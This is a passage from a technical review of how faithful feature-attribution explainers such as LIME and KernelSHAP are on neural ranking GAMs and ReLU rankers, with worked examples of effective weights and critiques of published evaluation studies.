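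These are some of the errors they report on real data, measured by cosine distance (0 means two lists of contributions point in the same direction). SHAPR is a version of SHAP for features that depend on each other.

| Dataset | Model | LIME | KernelSHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Additive network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
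| COMPAS (reoffending) | Additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Additive network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO (credit) | Additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO (credit) | Additive network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST (digits) | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

KernelSHAP is almost exact on the tabular data, as the formula predicts, but its lead over LIME may be exaggerated because only the SHAP methods received the true means. Suppose a model has true terms (1.5, 0.9) with means (1.2, 0.2). An explainer that returned zero for both features would become (1.2, 0.2) after the conversion, at a cosine distance of 0.07 from the truth. That is closer than LIME gets in all but one row of the table. Subtracting the means from the reference avoids this problem, because each explainer is then scored only on the numbers it produced.

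Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features and the number and order of the interactions, and KernelSHAP had the lowest average error. These averages cover different sets of formulas, since KernelSHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%.

An explainer's attributions can add up to an accurate prediction of the model's output and still credit the wrong features. On the real datasets, the rank correlation between explainers' prediction accuracy and their attribution accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across datasets and models.

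### The neural ranking GAM

A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each straight line $w_jx_j$ with a curve $f_j(x_j)$. In the neural ranking GAM of Zhuang and colleagues, each curve is a small feed-forward network with one feature as its input and one number as its output. The ranker adds up these outputs, the sub-scores:

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}f_j(x_j).$$

The sub-networks train together, but each takes only its own feature as input. One might learn that a page's relevance rises with its length up to a point and then falls. It could not learn that length matters less when the title matches the query, because that is an interaction between two features. A plot of a sub-network's output against its feature therefore shows everything the ranker does with that feature.

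In the variant where the query sets the weights of the document features, separate networks turn the query features $q$ into weights $a_j(q)$, and the score becomes

$$F(q,x)=\sum_j a_j(q)\,f_j(x_j).$$

Within one query the weights are fixed numbers, so the weighted sub-scores can serve as a reference. Suppose distance has a sub-score of 0.5 in two searches, with a weight of 0.8 in a search for hotels and 0.1 in a search for a convention centre. Its weighted sub-score is 0.4 in the hotel search and 0.05 in the other. The background documents should come from the same query, because a row from another query would bring its own query features, and the product $a_j(q)f_j(x_j)$ is not additive in the query and the document together.

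### Centring the sub-scores

The size of a sub-score is partly arbitrary, so a sub-score is not yet a finished attribution. Consider again the document with sub-scores (1.5, 0.9). If we subtract 1 from every output of the first sub-network and add 1 to every output of the second, the ranker gives every document the same score as before, but this document's sub-scores become (0.5, 1.9). The larger sub-score now belongs to feature 2 instead of feature 1.

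Subtracting each sub-network's mean output solves this. The means are (1.2, 0.2) before the change and (0.2, 1.2) after it, so the centred sub-scores are (0.3, 0.7) both times, and feature 2 ranks first whatever the constants are.

A ranking loss that uses only differences between scores makes the problem worse, because it leaves even the sum of the constants undetermined. In ordinary regression, the training data fix that sum, because the predictions have to be at the right level.

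For a background set $B$, the centred reference is

$$c_j=f_j(x_j)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}f_j(b_j).$$

It needs only one pass of the background through each sub-network. To match KernelSHAP, $B$ must be the dataset KernelSHAP used. The average document cannot replace it because the sub-networks are not linear.

For the margin between two documents, no centring is necessary. Feature $j$'s share is $f_j(x_j)-f_j(y_j)$ for documents $x$ and $y$, and any constant cancels.

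### The Yahoo study and its two measures

Rahnama and colleagues trained a neural ranking GAM on data from the Yahoo! Learning-To-Rank Challenge, which describes each document with 700 numerical features scaled from 0 to 1. Yahoo does not disclose what the features mean. They removed the features that appeared in fewer than half of the training documents, then kept the 100 that correlated most strongly with relevance. The model reached an NDCG of 0.779. The researchers picked 20 test queries at random, each with 23 documents, and explained the documents that the model ranked 2nd and 10th, so each average is taken over 20 explanations.

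Their reference was the list of sub-scores, and they mention no centring. Against it they tested KernelSHAP, the standard LIME package, LIRME, the three versions of EXS, random attributions and four new variants of LIME. The new variants all label a perturbed copy by whether it outscores the document at a chosen rank, and fit a ridge regression to those labels. They differ in how they make the copies:

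- Gaussian sampling adds normally distributed noise to the document's features.
- Latin hypercube sampling (LHS) cuts each feature's range into equal intervals and draws one value from each, which spreads the copies evenly.
- DLIME makes copies with LHS, groups them into clusters and keeps the cluster nearest the document.
- SMOTE interpolates between documents in the neighbourhood of the one it explains.

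One of the two measures is Overlap AUC, which the researchers introduced. For each $k$ from 1 to 100, it takes the $k$ most important features in the explanation and in the reference, and finds the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{Overlap}(k)=\frac{|\text{Top}_k(\text{explanation})\cap\text{Top}_k(\text{reference})|}{k}.$$

It then takes the area under the curve of these shares. The study does not explain the scale of the resulting scores. A random explanation has an expected overlap of $k/100$ at depth $k$, so the area should be about 50, or about 0.5 after division by the number of features. In the tables, random explanations score about 1.9. If the scores are averages multiplied by some constant, 1.9 corresponds to about 0.5 and the study's best score, 2.46, to about 0.65. This is a guess, but it fits a box plot in the same study that shows overlaps between 0.50 and 0.75.

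Overlap AUC counts all depths equally, so the order of the many minor features has a large effect. An explanation that ranked the ten most important features perfectly and the other ninety at random would score about 0.71 on average.

The other measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), gives more weight to the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists that may be incomplete or share only some of their items, such as the results of two search engines. With $A_d$ and $B_d$ for the first $d$ items of the two lists,

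$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}.$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fall with depth. For example, the lists (A, B, C) and (B, A, D) have different first items, but they share both of their first two items and two of their first three. With $p=0.9$, these three depths contribute 0.144 to the RBO, out of a possible 0.271.

Rahnama and colleagues print a different formula:

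$$(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{n}p^k\,\frac{\min(k,m)}{k\,m}+p^n\,\frac{n}{m},$$

where $n$ is the depth of the comparison and $m$ the length of the reference list. It has no term for the items that the lists share. When $n$ is no larger than $m$, it simplifies to $\bigl(p(1-p^n)+np^n\bigr)/m$, which is the same for every explanation, good or bad. The reported scores do vary, so the researchers' code must calculate something else. It may well be the correct measure, since the formula of Webber and colleagues gives random orders of 100 features an average of about 0.19 when $p$ is 0.95, close to the study's random scores. The study does not give its value of $p$.

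### What the scores show

These are the results with the largest sample size, 5,000 copies per explanation:

| Explainer | Overlap AUC, rank 2 | RBO, rank 2 | Overlap AUC, rank 10 | RBO, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME variant, LHS | 2.46 | 0.21 | 2.31 | 0.23 |
| LIME variant, Gaussian | 2.44 | 0.20 | 2.31 | 0.19 |
| LIME variant, DLIME | 2.42 | 0.19 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| LIME variant, SMOTE | 2.12 | 0.19 | 2.13 | 0.19 |
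| EXS, score-based | 1.99 | 0.22 | 1.96 | 0.22 |
| LIRME | 1.98 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| EXS, top-k binary | 1.96 | 0.15 | 1.94 | 0.16 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.96 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 0.21 |
| LIME, standard package | 1.94 | 0.19 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| EXS, rank-based | 1.90 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 0.19 |
| Random | 1.93 | 0.19 | 1.93 | 0.20 |

The attributions in the random row do not depend on the sample size, so the variation in their overlap across the five sample sizes, from 1.85 to 1.93 at rank 2, is a measure of noise. KernelSHAP's overlap of 1.96 is barely outside that range. The LHS, Gaussian and DLIME variants lead by far too much for noise of this kind to explain.

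On RBO, random attributions scored between 0.19 and 0.22 and no explainer scored above 0.24, so the measure hardly separates the explainers. Only the top-k binary version of EXS stood out, scoring between 0.11 and 0.16, clearly worse than chance. The researchers claim that their variants are more faithful on both measures, but only the overlap scores support this.

They also conclude that most explanations are more faithful for the 10th document than for the 2nd. They attribute this to unbalanced samples, since few perturbed copies can outscore a document near the top. However, their three best variants have higher overlaps for the 2nd document at every sample size, though sample imbalance may still be a problem.

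SMOTE's sampling probably explains its weaker result. If it interpolates among a document and its ten nearest neighbours, all the copies lie in a space of at most ten dimensions, however many it makes, and that is too few to determine separate coefficients for 100 features. The researchers nevertheless praise SMOTE because its explanations of the 2nd and 10th documents overlap least, which they take as a sign that it uses the predicted rank. But noise would also make explanations differ, and the reference itself changes little with rank. Of the ten features that most often reach the reference's top ten at rank 2, nine are also among the ten most frequent at rank 10.

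### Why KernelSHAP might score like random numbers

Sampling error is an unlikely cause. For an additive model, the average outputs that KernelSHAP fits are an exactly linear function of which features it keeps, so a few hundred samples should recover the coefficients for 100 features. KernelSHAP's scores were identical at every sample size from 500 to 5,000. Either it had converged by 500 samples, or the code never passed it the sample size.

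The missing centring is a plausible cause, since KernelSHAP measures contributions relative to the mean of the test data, while the reference includes whatever constants the sub-networks learned. The lists of top features support the idea that the explainers and the reference measure different things. KernelSHAP, standard LIME, LIRME and score-based EXS agree too much for their results to be random, since features 2, 20, 58 and 89 are among the ten most frequent for all four at both ranks. None of these features is among the reference's ten.

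But centring probably cannot explain everything. If arbitrary constants dominated the reference, no explainer should have matched it, but six of the Gaussian variant's ten most frequent features at rank 2 are also among the reference's ten.

The implementation could be at fault instead. KernelSHAP and standard LIME kept a feature-selection step that the new variants skip. Carmichael and Scheirer switched off the corresponding option in KernelSHAP because it would have removed far too many features. But selection alone should not reduce an explainer's performance to chance, because an explainer that kept the right ten features would still have a high overlap. A mismatch in how two parts of the code number the features would produce the observed pattern, though nothing in the study shows that this happened.

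The measure is another possibility, because Rahnama and colleagues do not state whether the "most important" features have the largest values or the largest absolute values. If the code ranked the explanation's features by one and the reference's by the other, strongly negative features would be at the top of one list and the bottom of the other.

The paper does not establish which of these is responsible. Anyone with the trained model could find out by subtracting each sub-network's mean over the test data from its output and comparing the results with KernelSHAP's, feature by feature. Without feature selection, the two lists should be almost identical. If they are, the explainer was right and the published reference used a different baseline. Otherwise, the code has an error.

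Until someone does this, the success of the LHS and Gaussian variants is also hard to interpret. They fit a linear model to feature values, so their coefficients estimate slopes rather than sub-scores. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, point out that a feature can have a negative derivative and still contribute positively to the output. For example, a long page might have a length sub-score well above average even though making the page longer would lower its score. An explainer that reported slopes perfectly would then get the sign of length's contribution wrong.

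### Correlated features

Ranking features are often strongly correlated, as the BM25 scores of a page's title and body are. Suppose feature 2 always equals feature 1 in the data, both have mean 0, and a ranker computes $F=2x_1$. For a document where both features are 1, the centred sub-scores are (2, 0), and KernelSHAP with an independent background gives the same values.

SHAPR estimates the model's average output given the known features. The value of feature 2 reveals the value of feature 1, so SHAPR's target is (1, 1), and even a perfect estimate of that target would look wrong against the sub-scores. This could account for part of SHAPR's error on the Boston data, but not for its poor results on the random formulas, because Carmichael and Scheirer drew those features independently, which makes the two targets the same.

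Correlation also limits what the reference reveals about the task. A second ranker with $F=x_1+x_2$ would give every real document the same score as the first, but its centred sub-scores would be (1, 1). Each list is faithful to its own network, but neither shows that one feature is more useful than the other for finding relevant documents. Two runs of the same training procedure could split the score between the features differently.

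KernelSHAP with an independent background runs the ranker on combinations of values that no real document has, such as a high BM25 score for the title with hardly any matching words on the page. This does no harm in an additive ranker, since each sub-network takes a single feature at an ordinary value. In a ranker with interactions, the output for such a document could be almost anything. An explainer can therefore pass every test on additive rankers and still fail on correlated features in a deep ranker.

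### Whether the results carry over to other rankers

Akhavan Rahnama (2025) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Local Feature Attribution Explanations*, that local explanations are faithful for linear regression but not for logistic regression, naive Bayes or neural ranking GAMs. He also finds that explainers made for regression consistently beat those made for ranking when the model is LambdaMART. He argues for references from interpretable models partly because they reduce the risk of wrongly blaming an explanation. But a reference with the wrong baseline also leads to wrongly blaming the explanation, so his conclusion about neural ranking GAMs is premature until someone rules out this error in the Yahoo study.

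Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on additive models should not be expected to do well on black boxes. The argument is reasonable if the additive test is sound, and it gives another reason to doubt the Yahoo result. A neural GAM should be easier for KernelSHAP to explain than LambdaMART, whose trees combine features. But in the LambdaMART study by Rahnama and colleagues, KernelSHAP did better than LIRME and EXS.

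An explainer's success on an additive model is weaker evidence than its failure, because explainers that are equivalent on additive models can give different results when features interact. For example, suppose a ranker outputs 1 if either of two yes-or-no features is "yes", and 0 otherwise. If a document has "yes" for both and every background document has "no" for both, changing one feature at a time never changes the output, so LPI gives both features zero, while their Shapley values are 0.5 each. A test on an additive model could not reveal this difference, because LPI and exact Shapley values differ only in sign on such models.

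An ordinary feed-forward ranker has no sub-scores, because all the features reach the score through shared hidden units. MatchEffects would place all the features in a single group, and the comparison would only check whether the attributions add up to the score. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that this would make their method uninformative for most deep networks.

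## Reading weights and activations in ordinary feed-forward rankers

An ordinary feed-forward ranker has no sub-scores to provide a reference attribution, but if its hidden units are ReLUs, a very common type, its weights can provide one. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so anyone with the weights can calculate the exact linear formula for the region containing a document. These regions are the nearest equivalent to the decision paths that Rahnama and Bütepage read from trees. The formula accounts exactly for one document's score, but subtracting two documents' formulas can give a badly wrong account of why one ranks higher.

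### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. Take a ranker with two features and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad F=2h_1+h_2.$$

Document A has features (0.8, 0.3), which give the two units sums of 0.5 and 0.1. Both units are on, so A scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. As long as both stay on, each unit simply equals its sum, and the score is

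$$2(x_1-x_2)+(x_1+x_2-1)=3x_1-x_2-1.$$

For document B (0.5, 0.3), the second unit's sum is −0.2. That unit is off, so the score is $2x_1-2x_2$, which is 0.4. For document C (0.2, 0.6), both units are off and the score is 0. The two units can combine in four ways:

| Units on | Where | Score | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $x_1>x_2$ and $x_1+x_2>1$ | $3x_1-x_2-1$ | A |
| $h_1$ only | $x_1>x_2$ and $x_1+x_2\le 1$ | $2x_1-2x_2$ | B |
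| $h_2$ only | $x_1\le x_2$ and $x_1+x_2>1$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ | – |
| Neither | $x_1\le x_2$ and $x_1+x_2\le 1$ | 0 | C |

The list of units that are on is the activation pattern, and all the inputs that share a pattern form a region. Each unit switches along a straight line, where its sum is zero, so every region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two documents in a region stays inside it. The formulas of neighbouring regions give the same score on their shared boundary, so the score doesn't jump when a document crosses it, but the slopes do.

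Further layers cut the regions into smaller ones. Within each first-layer region, the second layer receives linear functions of the features, so its units also switch along straight lines. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has two input features, two units in the first layer and four in the second. The first layer divides the input square into four regions, and the second divides these into 22.

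### Multiplying out the weight matrices

The same substitution works for any number of layers. Let layer $l$ have the weight matrix $W_l$ and the biases $b_l$, and let $D_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. With $h_0=x$, each layer computes

$$h_l=D_l\,(W_l h_{l-1}+b_l).$$

The output layer multiplies the last hidden layer by the weights $v$ and adds a constant $c$. Substituting each layer into the next gives $F(x)=\tilde w x+\tilde b$, where

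$$\tilde w=v\,D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1,\qquad \tilde b=c+\sum_{l=1}^{L} v\,D_LW_L\cdots D_{l+1}W_{l+1}\,D_l b_l.$$

The entries of $\tilde w$ are the effective weights, and $\tilde b$ is the effective bias. Multiplying by $D_l$ has the same effect as deleting the inactive units from layer $l$. For document B, it deletes the second unit:

$$\tilde w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde b=0.$$

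For A, nothing drops out, and the result is (3, −1) with a bias of −1.

The effective weights are also the gradient of the score, so standard software can calculate them in one backward pass. The bias is then the score minus $\tilde w x$. If the bias is instead calculated from the formula, $\tilde w x+\tilde b$ should equal the ranker's score up to rounding error, which makes mistakes in the code easy to catch.

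### OpenBox and unwrapping

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) published this derivation for classifiers, under the name OpenBox, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Their version covers any piecewise linear activation function. The slopes of the pieces in use replace the ones in $D_l$, and the intercepts of those pieces are added to the bias.

If each of $N$ hidden units can be in $k$ states, there are up to $k^N$ patterns. OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, avoids listing them all by running each training example through the network and computing a linear classifier only when a new pattern appears. One of their networks had 22 hidden units and so about 4.2 million possible patterns, but 20,000 training points produced only 266.

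OpenBox also explains why an input belongs to its region by listing the inequalities that define the region and dropping the redundant ones. For B, the remaining inequalities are $x_1>x_2$ and $x_1+x_2\le1$. The weights (2, −2) don't include these boundaries, so they don't show that once $x_1$ passes 0.7, a second unit switches on and the score climbs faster.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images from each of two tasks, telling boots from bags and coats from pullovers. OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly, which follows from the algebra. LIME's surrogate did not, and some of its predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1. In a more informative test, they set the pixels with the largest weights to zero. The network's predictions changed more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME.

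Sudjianto and colleagues called their extraction "unwrapping" and applied it to house prices, credit risk and simulated data. They also counted the training examples in each region. A network with four layers of 40 units, trained on about 7,900 credit records, had 7,423 regions, each with its own linear formula, so at least 6,900 of them must have held a single record. A much smaller network for home loans, with two layers of five units, had 62 regions, and only 14 of them held a single record or a single class.

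They regard the formulas of very small regions as unreliable, so they merge similar neighbouring regions and fit a new linear model to each group. On the credit records, merging left fewer than two linear models on average, and the test AUC (the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one) rose slightly, from 0.800 to 0.805. Merging is useful for finding out that a network is needlessly complicated, but the new models give poor reference attributions because they are fitted to the training labels and no longer describe what the original network computes. The network's own formula for a region is exact even if the region contains only one record.

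*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the method to convolutional and graph networks and to some networks that multiply features together. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends it by building explanations from subsets of the active units instead of all of them. In the example, A's weight of −1 on $x_2$ is the sum of −2 through the first unit and +1 through the second. Looking at each unit separately shows that $x_2$ both helps and hurts A, which can't be seen from the total.

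None of these studies tests a ranker, but the derivation doesn't depend on the task, so it applies directly to any ReLU ranker that takes a feature vector and outputs one number.

### Scoring explainers against effective weights

Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, used OpenBox to score explainers. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units to sort images of clothes and handwritten digits into ten classes. For each test image, they took the network's effective weights as the "ground truth". Since there were ten outputs, the reference for a class was the average difference between that class's weights and those of each other class.

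They also adapted LIME to this target by fitting the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities instead of one class's probability. This logarithm is exactly linear within a region. They measured error by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the explainer's weights and the true ones.

LIME's error depended heavily on how far its variants were from the image. If they were too far away, some fell into regions with different weights. The error also rose when they were too close, because of saturation. When a classifier is almost certain, its probabilities hardly change between neighbouring variants, and rounding errors outweigh the differences. Cong and colleagues tried distances of $10^{-2}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$, and found no single distance that suited every model and image.

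LIME did far worse with ridge regression than with ordinary linear regression, because the ridge penalty flattened the surrogate into a constant when it was fitted to close variants. LIRME also uses ridge regression, so the same could happen to it if someone shrank its neighbourhood without reducing the penalty.

Cong and colleagues' own method, OpenAPI, does not require choosing a distance. For an input with $d$ features, it samples $d+1$ points in a cube around the input and looks for one linear formula that exactly fits the input and all the sampled points. If any point lies in a different region, then with probability 1 no such formula exists, and OpenAPI halves the cube's edge and tries again. On the neural networks, this took between 10 and 11 rounds on average. The cube's edge started at 1, so the final cubes were typically between 0.001 and 0.002 wide, for pixel values between 0 and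 1.

Such small cubes limit what we can conclude about LIME from the experiment, because people usually run LIME with far wider neighbourhoods to find out what matters over a range of inputs. The experiment is a fair test of whether LIME can recover the slopes at a point, but it does not test contributions. LIME can recover the slopes with the right surrogate and distance.

The same reference is also harder to use for the margin between two documents. Cong and colleagues subtract the weights of two classes for the same image, which is exact because both classes share that image's activation pattern. A ranking margin compares one output for two different documents, whose activation patterns may differ.

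### How two exact formulas give a wrong margin

A and B differ only in $x_1$, so $x_1$ must account for their whole margin of 0.7. Multiplying the effective weights by the feature values gives exact contributions to each score, but their difference is wrong:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | −0.3 | −1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A minus B | 1.4 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.7 |

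The bottom row has the right total, but its attribution to $x_1$ is twice what it should be, and its attribution to $x_2$ is 0.3 although both documents have the same $x_2$. The rest of the discrepancy is in the bias term, which is not a property of either document.

Subtraction works for a linear ranker because both documents share one set of weights and one bias. Here, the higher $x_1$ switches on the second unit, which changes the weight of $x_2$ from −2 to −1 and therefore changes its contribution. The 0.3 that the subtraction assigns to $x_2$ is therefore an effect of $x_1$.

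The bias of −1 has the same origin. Contributions from zero should start from the score of an all-zero document, which is 0. A's formula would give that document a score of −1, because (0, 0) lies outside A's region. The two sets of contributions start from different baselines, and neither the weights nor the feature values show this.

For any two documents $a$ and $b$, one can separate the sound part of the margin from the rest:

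$$F(a)-F(b)=\tilde w_a\cdot(a-b)+\bigl[(\tilde w_a-\tilde w_b)\cdot b+\tilde b_a-\tilde b_b\bigr].$$

The first term attributes the margin to differences between the documents. The bracket is an error term that arises because the formulas differ. With A's weights, the first term gives $x_1$ a share of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 instead of the correct 0.7, and the bracket is −0.2. With B's weights, the share is 0.6 and the bracket is +0.1.

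We can get it by following $x_1$ from B's value to A's. The slope is 2 from 0.5 to 0.7 and 3 from 0.7 to 0.8, so the score rises by 0.4 and then by 0.3. When several features differ, integrated gradients does the same along a straight line from B to A.

If both documents have the same activation pattern, the bracket is zero and $\tilde w\cdot(a-b)$ accounts for the margin exactly. A document at (0.9, 0.3) has the same pattern as A and beats it by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, all due to $x_1$. Checking which pairs qualify is easy, but the number varies enormously between networks. In the network that Sudjianto and colleagues trained on credit records, hardly any pairs would qualify. Chu and colleagues trained a network on images of coats and pullovers, with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and mostly near zero, and 98% of the training images shared one activation pattern.

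Even when the document and background share an activation pattern, the linear formula may not give the Shapley values. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) derives exact SHAP values from a region's linear formula, for a background in the same region. KernelSHAP, however, also runs the ranker on mixtures of the document and the background, so the formula matches it only if the mixtures lie in the region too. For example, the document (0.9, 0.8) and the background (0.6, 0.5) both switch on both units, and the formula divides their margin of 0.6 into 0.9 for $x_1$ and −0.3 for $x_2$. But the mixture (0.6, 0.8) switches off the first unit, so the correct Shapley values, which KernelSHAP would return, are 0.7 and −0.1.

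### Dead regions and saturation

Document C lies in a dead region, where both units are off. Its effective weights are (0, 0) and its effective bias is 0. In a deeper network, one layer with every unit off is enough to make the output constant, because that layer passes only zeros to the next.

The zeros correctly measure sensitivity, since small changes to C don't change its score. But raising $x_1$ to 0.8 raises the score to 0.8, so a low $x_1$ is part of the reason C ranks last. The Shapley values for C, with A as the baseline, are −0.95 for $x_1$ and −0.15 for $x_2$. An explainer that returned these values would be right, but scoring it against a reference made of effective weights would count both values as wrong.

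Dead regions also make explanations harder to score. A rank correlation with a list of identical zeros is undefined, so a researcher has to drop such documents or assign the correlation an arbitrary value. If the ranker puts most irrelevant documents in a dead region, dropping them leaves the explainers untested on a large part of the collection. The ranker also gives all of those documents the same score, so their order depends on something other than the network.

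A similar problem can occur with all the units on if a feature saturates, meaning that it has had its full effect and small changes to it no longer affect the score. Suppose a one-feature ranker computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-0.5)$, which rises to 0.5 and then stays level. At $x=0.9$ the two slopes cancel, so the effective weight is 0 and the bias is 0.5. The formula therefore attributes the entire score to the bias, even though the feature is the ranker's only input.

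Saturation affects black-box explainers too. Chu and colleagues found that most of the probabilities for the boots and bags in their experiment were very close to 0 or 1, and they give this as the reason LIME did particularly badly there. Explaining a ranker's raw score avoids the saturation caused by turning scores into probabilities, but not saturation inside the network.

### Garson's and Olden's measures

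Researchers were reading importance from network weights long before these derivations. Garson's measure, from 1991, and Olden's later connection-weight measure give each feature one number for the whole network. Neither takes any account of which units are on. For a network with one hidden layer, let $w_{ji}$ be the weight from feature $i$ to unit $j$, and $v_j$ the weight from unit $j$ to the output. The measures are

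$$\text{Garson}_i=\frac{\sum_j |v_j|\,\dfrac{|w_{ji}|}{\sum_k |w_{jk}|}}{\sum_j |v_j|},\qquad \text{Olden}_i=\sum_j v_j\,w_{ji}.$$

Garson's measure splits each unit's importance among the features in proportion to the sizes of their weights. In the example, both units give their two features weights of equal size, so each feature gets 50%. Olden's measure gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for $x_1$ and 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1 for $x_2$.

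Two different formulas go by Garson's name. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), which models radon levels in an underground laboratory, puts $v_j$ in both the numerator and the denominator of each unit's share. The $v_j$ cancels, so a unit with almost no influence on the output counts as much as any other. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* spells out the cancellation.

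*Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses the version above, which keeps the output weights but has a different flaw. It can assign different importances in two networks that give every document the same score. Multiplying all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU by 10, and dividing its output weight by 10, leaves every score unchanged but can change Garson's percentages. If the first unit in the example computed $\mathrm{relu}(3x_1-x_2)$, feature 1 would get 67% before this rescaling and 54% after it. Olden's measure doesn't have this problem, because the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel in the product.

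Olden's values for the example equal A's effective weights because his formula is the one for effective weights with every unit on. The formula is right for A but wrong for B, whose effective weights are (2, −2), and for C, whose effective weights are zero. For a document at (0.4, 0.9), where only the second unit is on, it gives $x_2$ the wrong sign, because raising $x_2$ raises the score. If the hidden units were linear instead of ReLUs, they would always be on. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes the related point that one can read contributions in a two-layer linear network directly from its coefficients.

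*Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* notes that Olden's measure also extends to several layers, as a product of all the weights along the path from input to output. With several layers, the assumption that every unit is on becomes harder to defend. Sudjianto and colleagues point out that some activation patterns never occur, whatever the input. If the all-on pattern is one of them, Olden's values describe a linear function that the network never computes.

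The main comparison of the two measures favours Olden's. An earlier review had compared eight methods on a real ecological dataset, where nobody knew the true importance of the variables. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) instead trained networks on simulated data with known relationships. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings of the variables was 0.92 for Olden's measure and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's measure came last, although it was the most widely used in ecology. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) also reports that Olden's measure has outperformed Garson's in various simulations.

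Garson's measure probably did poorly partly because it uses absolute values. In the example, the two routes from $x_2$ to the score partly cancel, but the measure counts both in full.

The simulations are weaker evidence that Olden's measure is faithful to a network. They compare the measure with each variable's known importance in the data, which may differ from its importance to the network, particularly if the variables are correlated. If the simulated relationships were close to linear, the comparison would also have favoured a measure that treats the network as linear. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) proposes an alternative that ignores the weights. It randomises one input at a time and records how much predictive ability the network loses. The paper also checks this method on simulated data, so the same caution applies.

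Neither measure is a suitable reference for explanations of single documents, because both would give A, B and C the same attribution even though the ranker treats the three quite differently.

### Smooth activations and normalisation layers

Effective weights require a piecewise linear activation function. Chu and colleagues leave smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh to future work. With a smooth activation, every unit is always partly on, to a degree that changes whenever the document moves. Replacing the ReLUs in the example with softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, a rounded ReLU, changes the gradient to (1.77, −0.72) at A and (1.55, −0.65) at B. These are still correct slopes, but neither set holds exactly over a whole region. The constant needed to make the linear formula match the score also changes from point to point, so it can no longer be read as a bias.

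Normalisation layers, which many networks use to keep activations at a steady size, are a separate complication that neither Chu and colleagues nor Sudjianto and colleagues address. Batch normalisation is harmless in a trained ranker, because it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation, and one can absorb these constants into the neighbouring weights. But if the software is still in training mode, the layer calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, so a document's score depends on the documents scored alongside it.

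Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the document's own activations, which depends on the features, so the network is not linear even while every ReLU keeps its state. Doubling all the inputs to such a layer, for example, leaves its output practically unchanged instead of doubling it. Holding the standard deviation fixed at the document's value restores a linear formula that gives the right score, but its weights are no longer the gradient. A researcher who does this should say so, since two people could otherwise extract different "exact" weights from the same ranker.

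### Very small regions

In a ReLU network without such layers, the remaining difficulty is that a region can be smaller than the neighbourhood an explainer uses. A's second unit is on by a margin of only 0.1. If LIME adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both features, more than a third of its variants will switch that unit off. An ordinary linear regression on many of these variants, with no weighting by distance, would return weights of about (2.6, −1.3).

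Those weights differ from A's effective weights of (3, −1), but they correctly describe the average slope over the neighbourhood that LIME sampled. The matching reference is therefore the average of the effective weights over the same variants, which takes only one backward pass per variant to calculate. In a network like the one for credit records, where almost every training example has its own region, this average could differ greatly from the weights at a single point.

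## Using gradient paths and propagation rules as the reference

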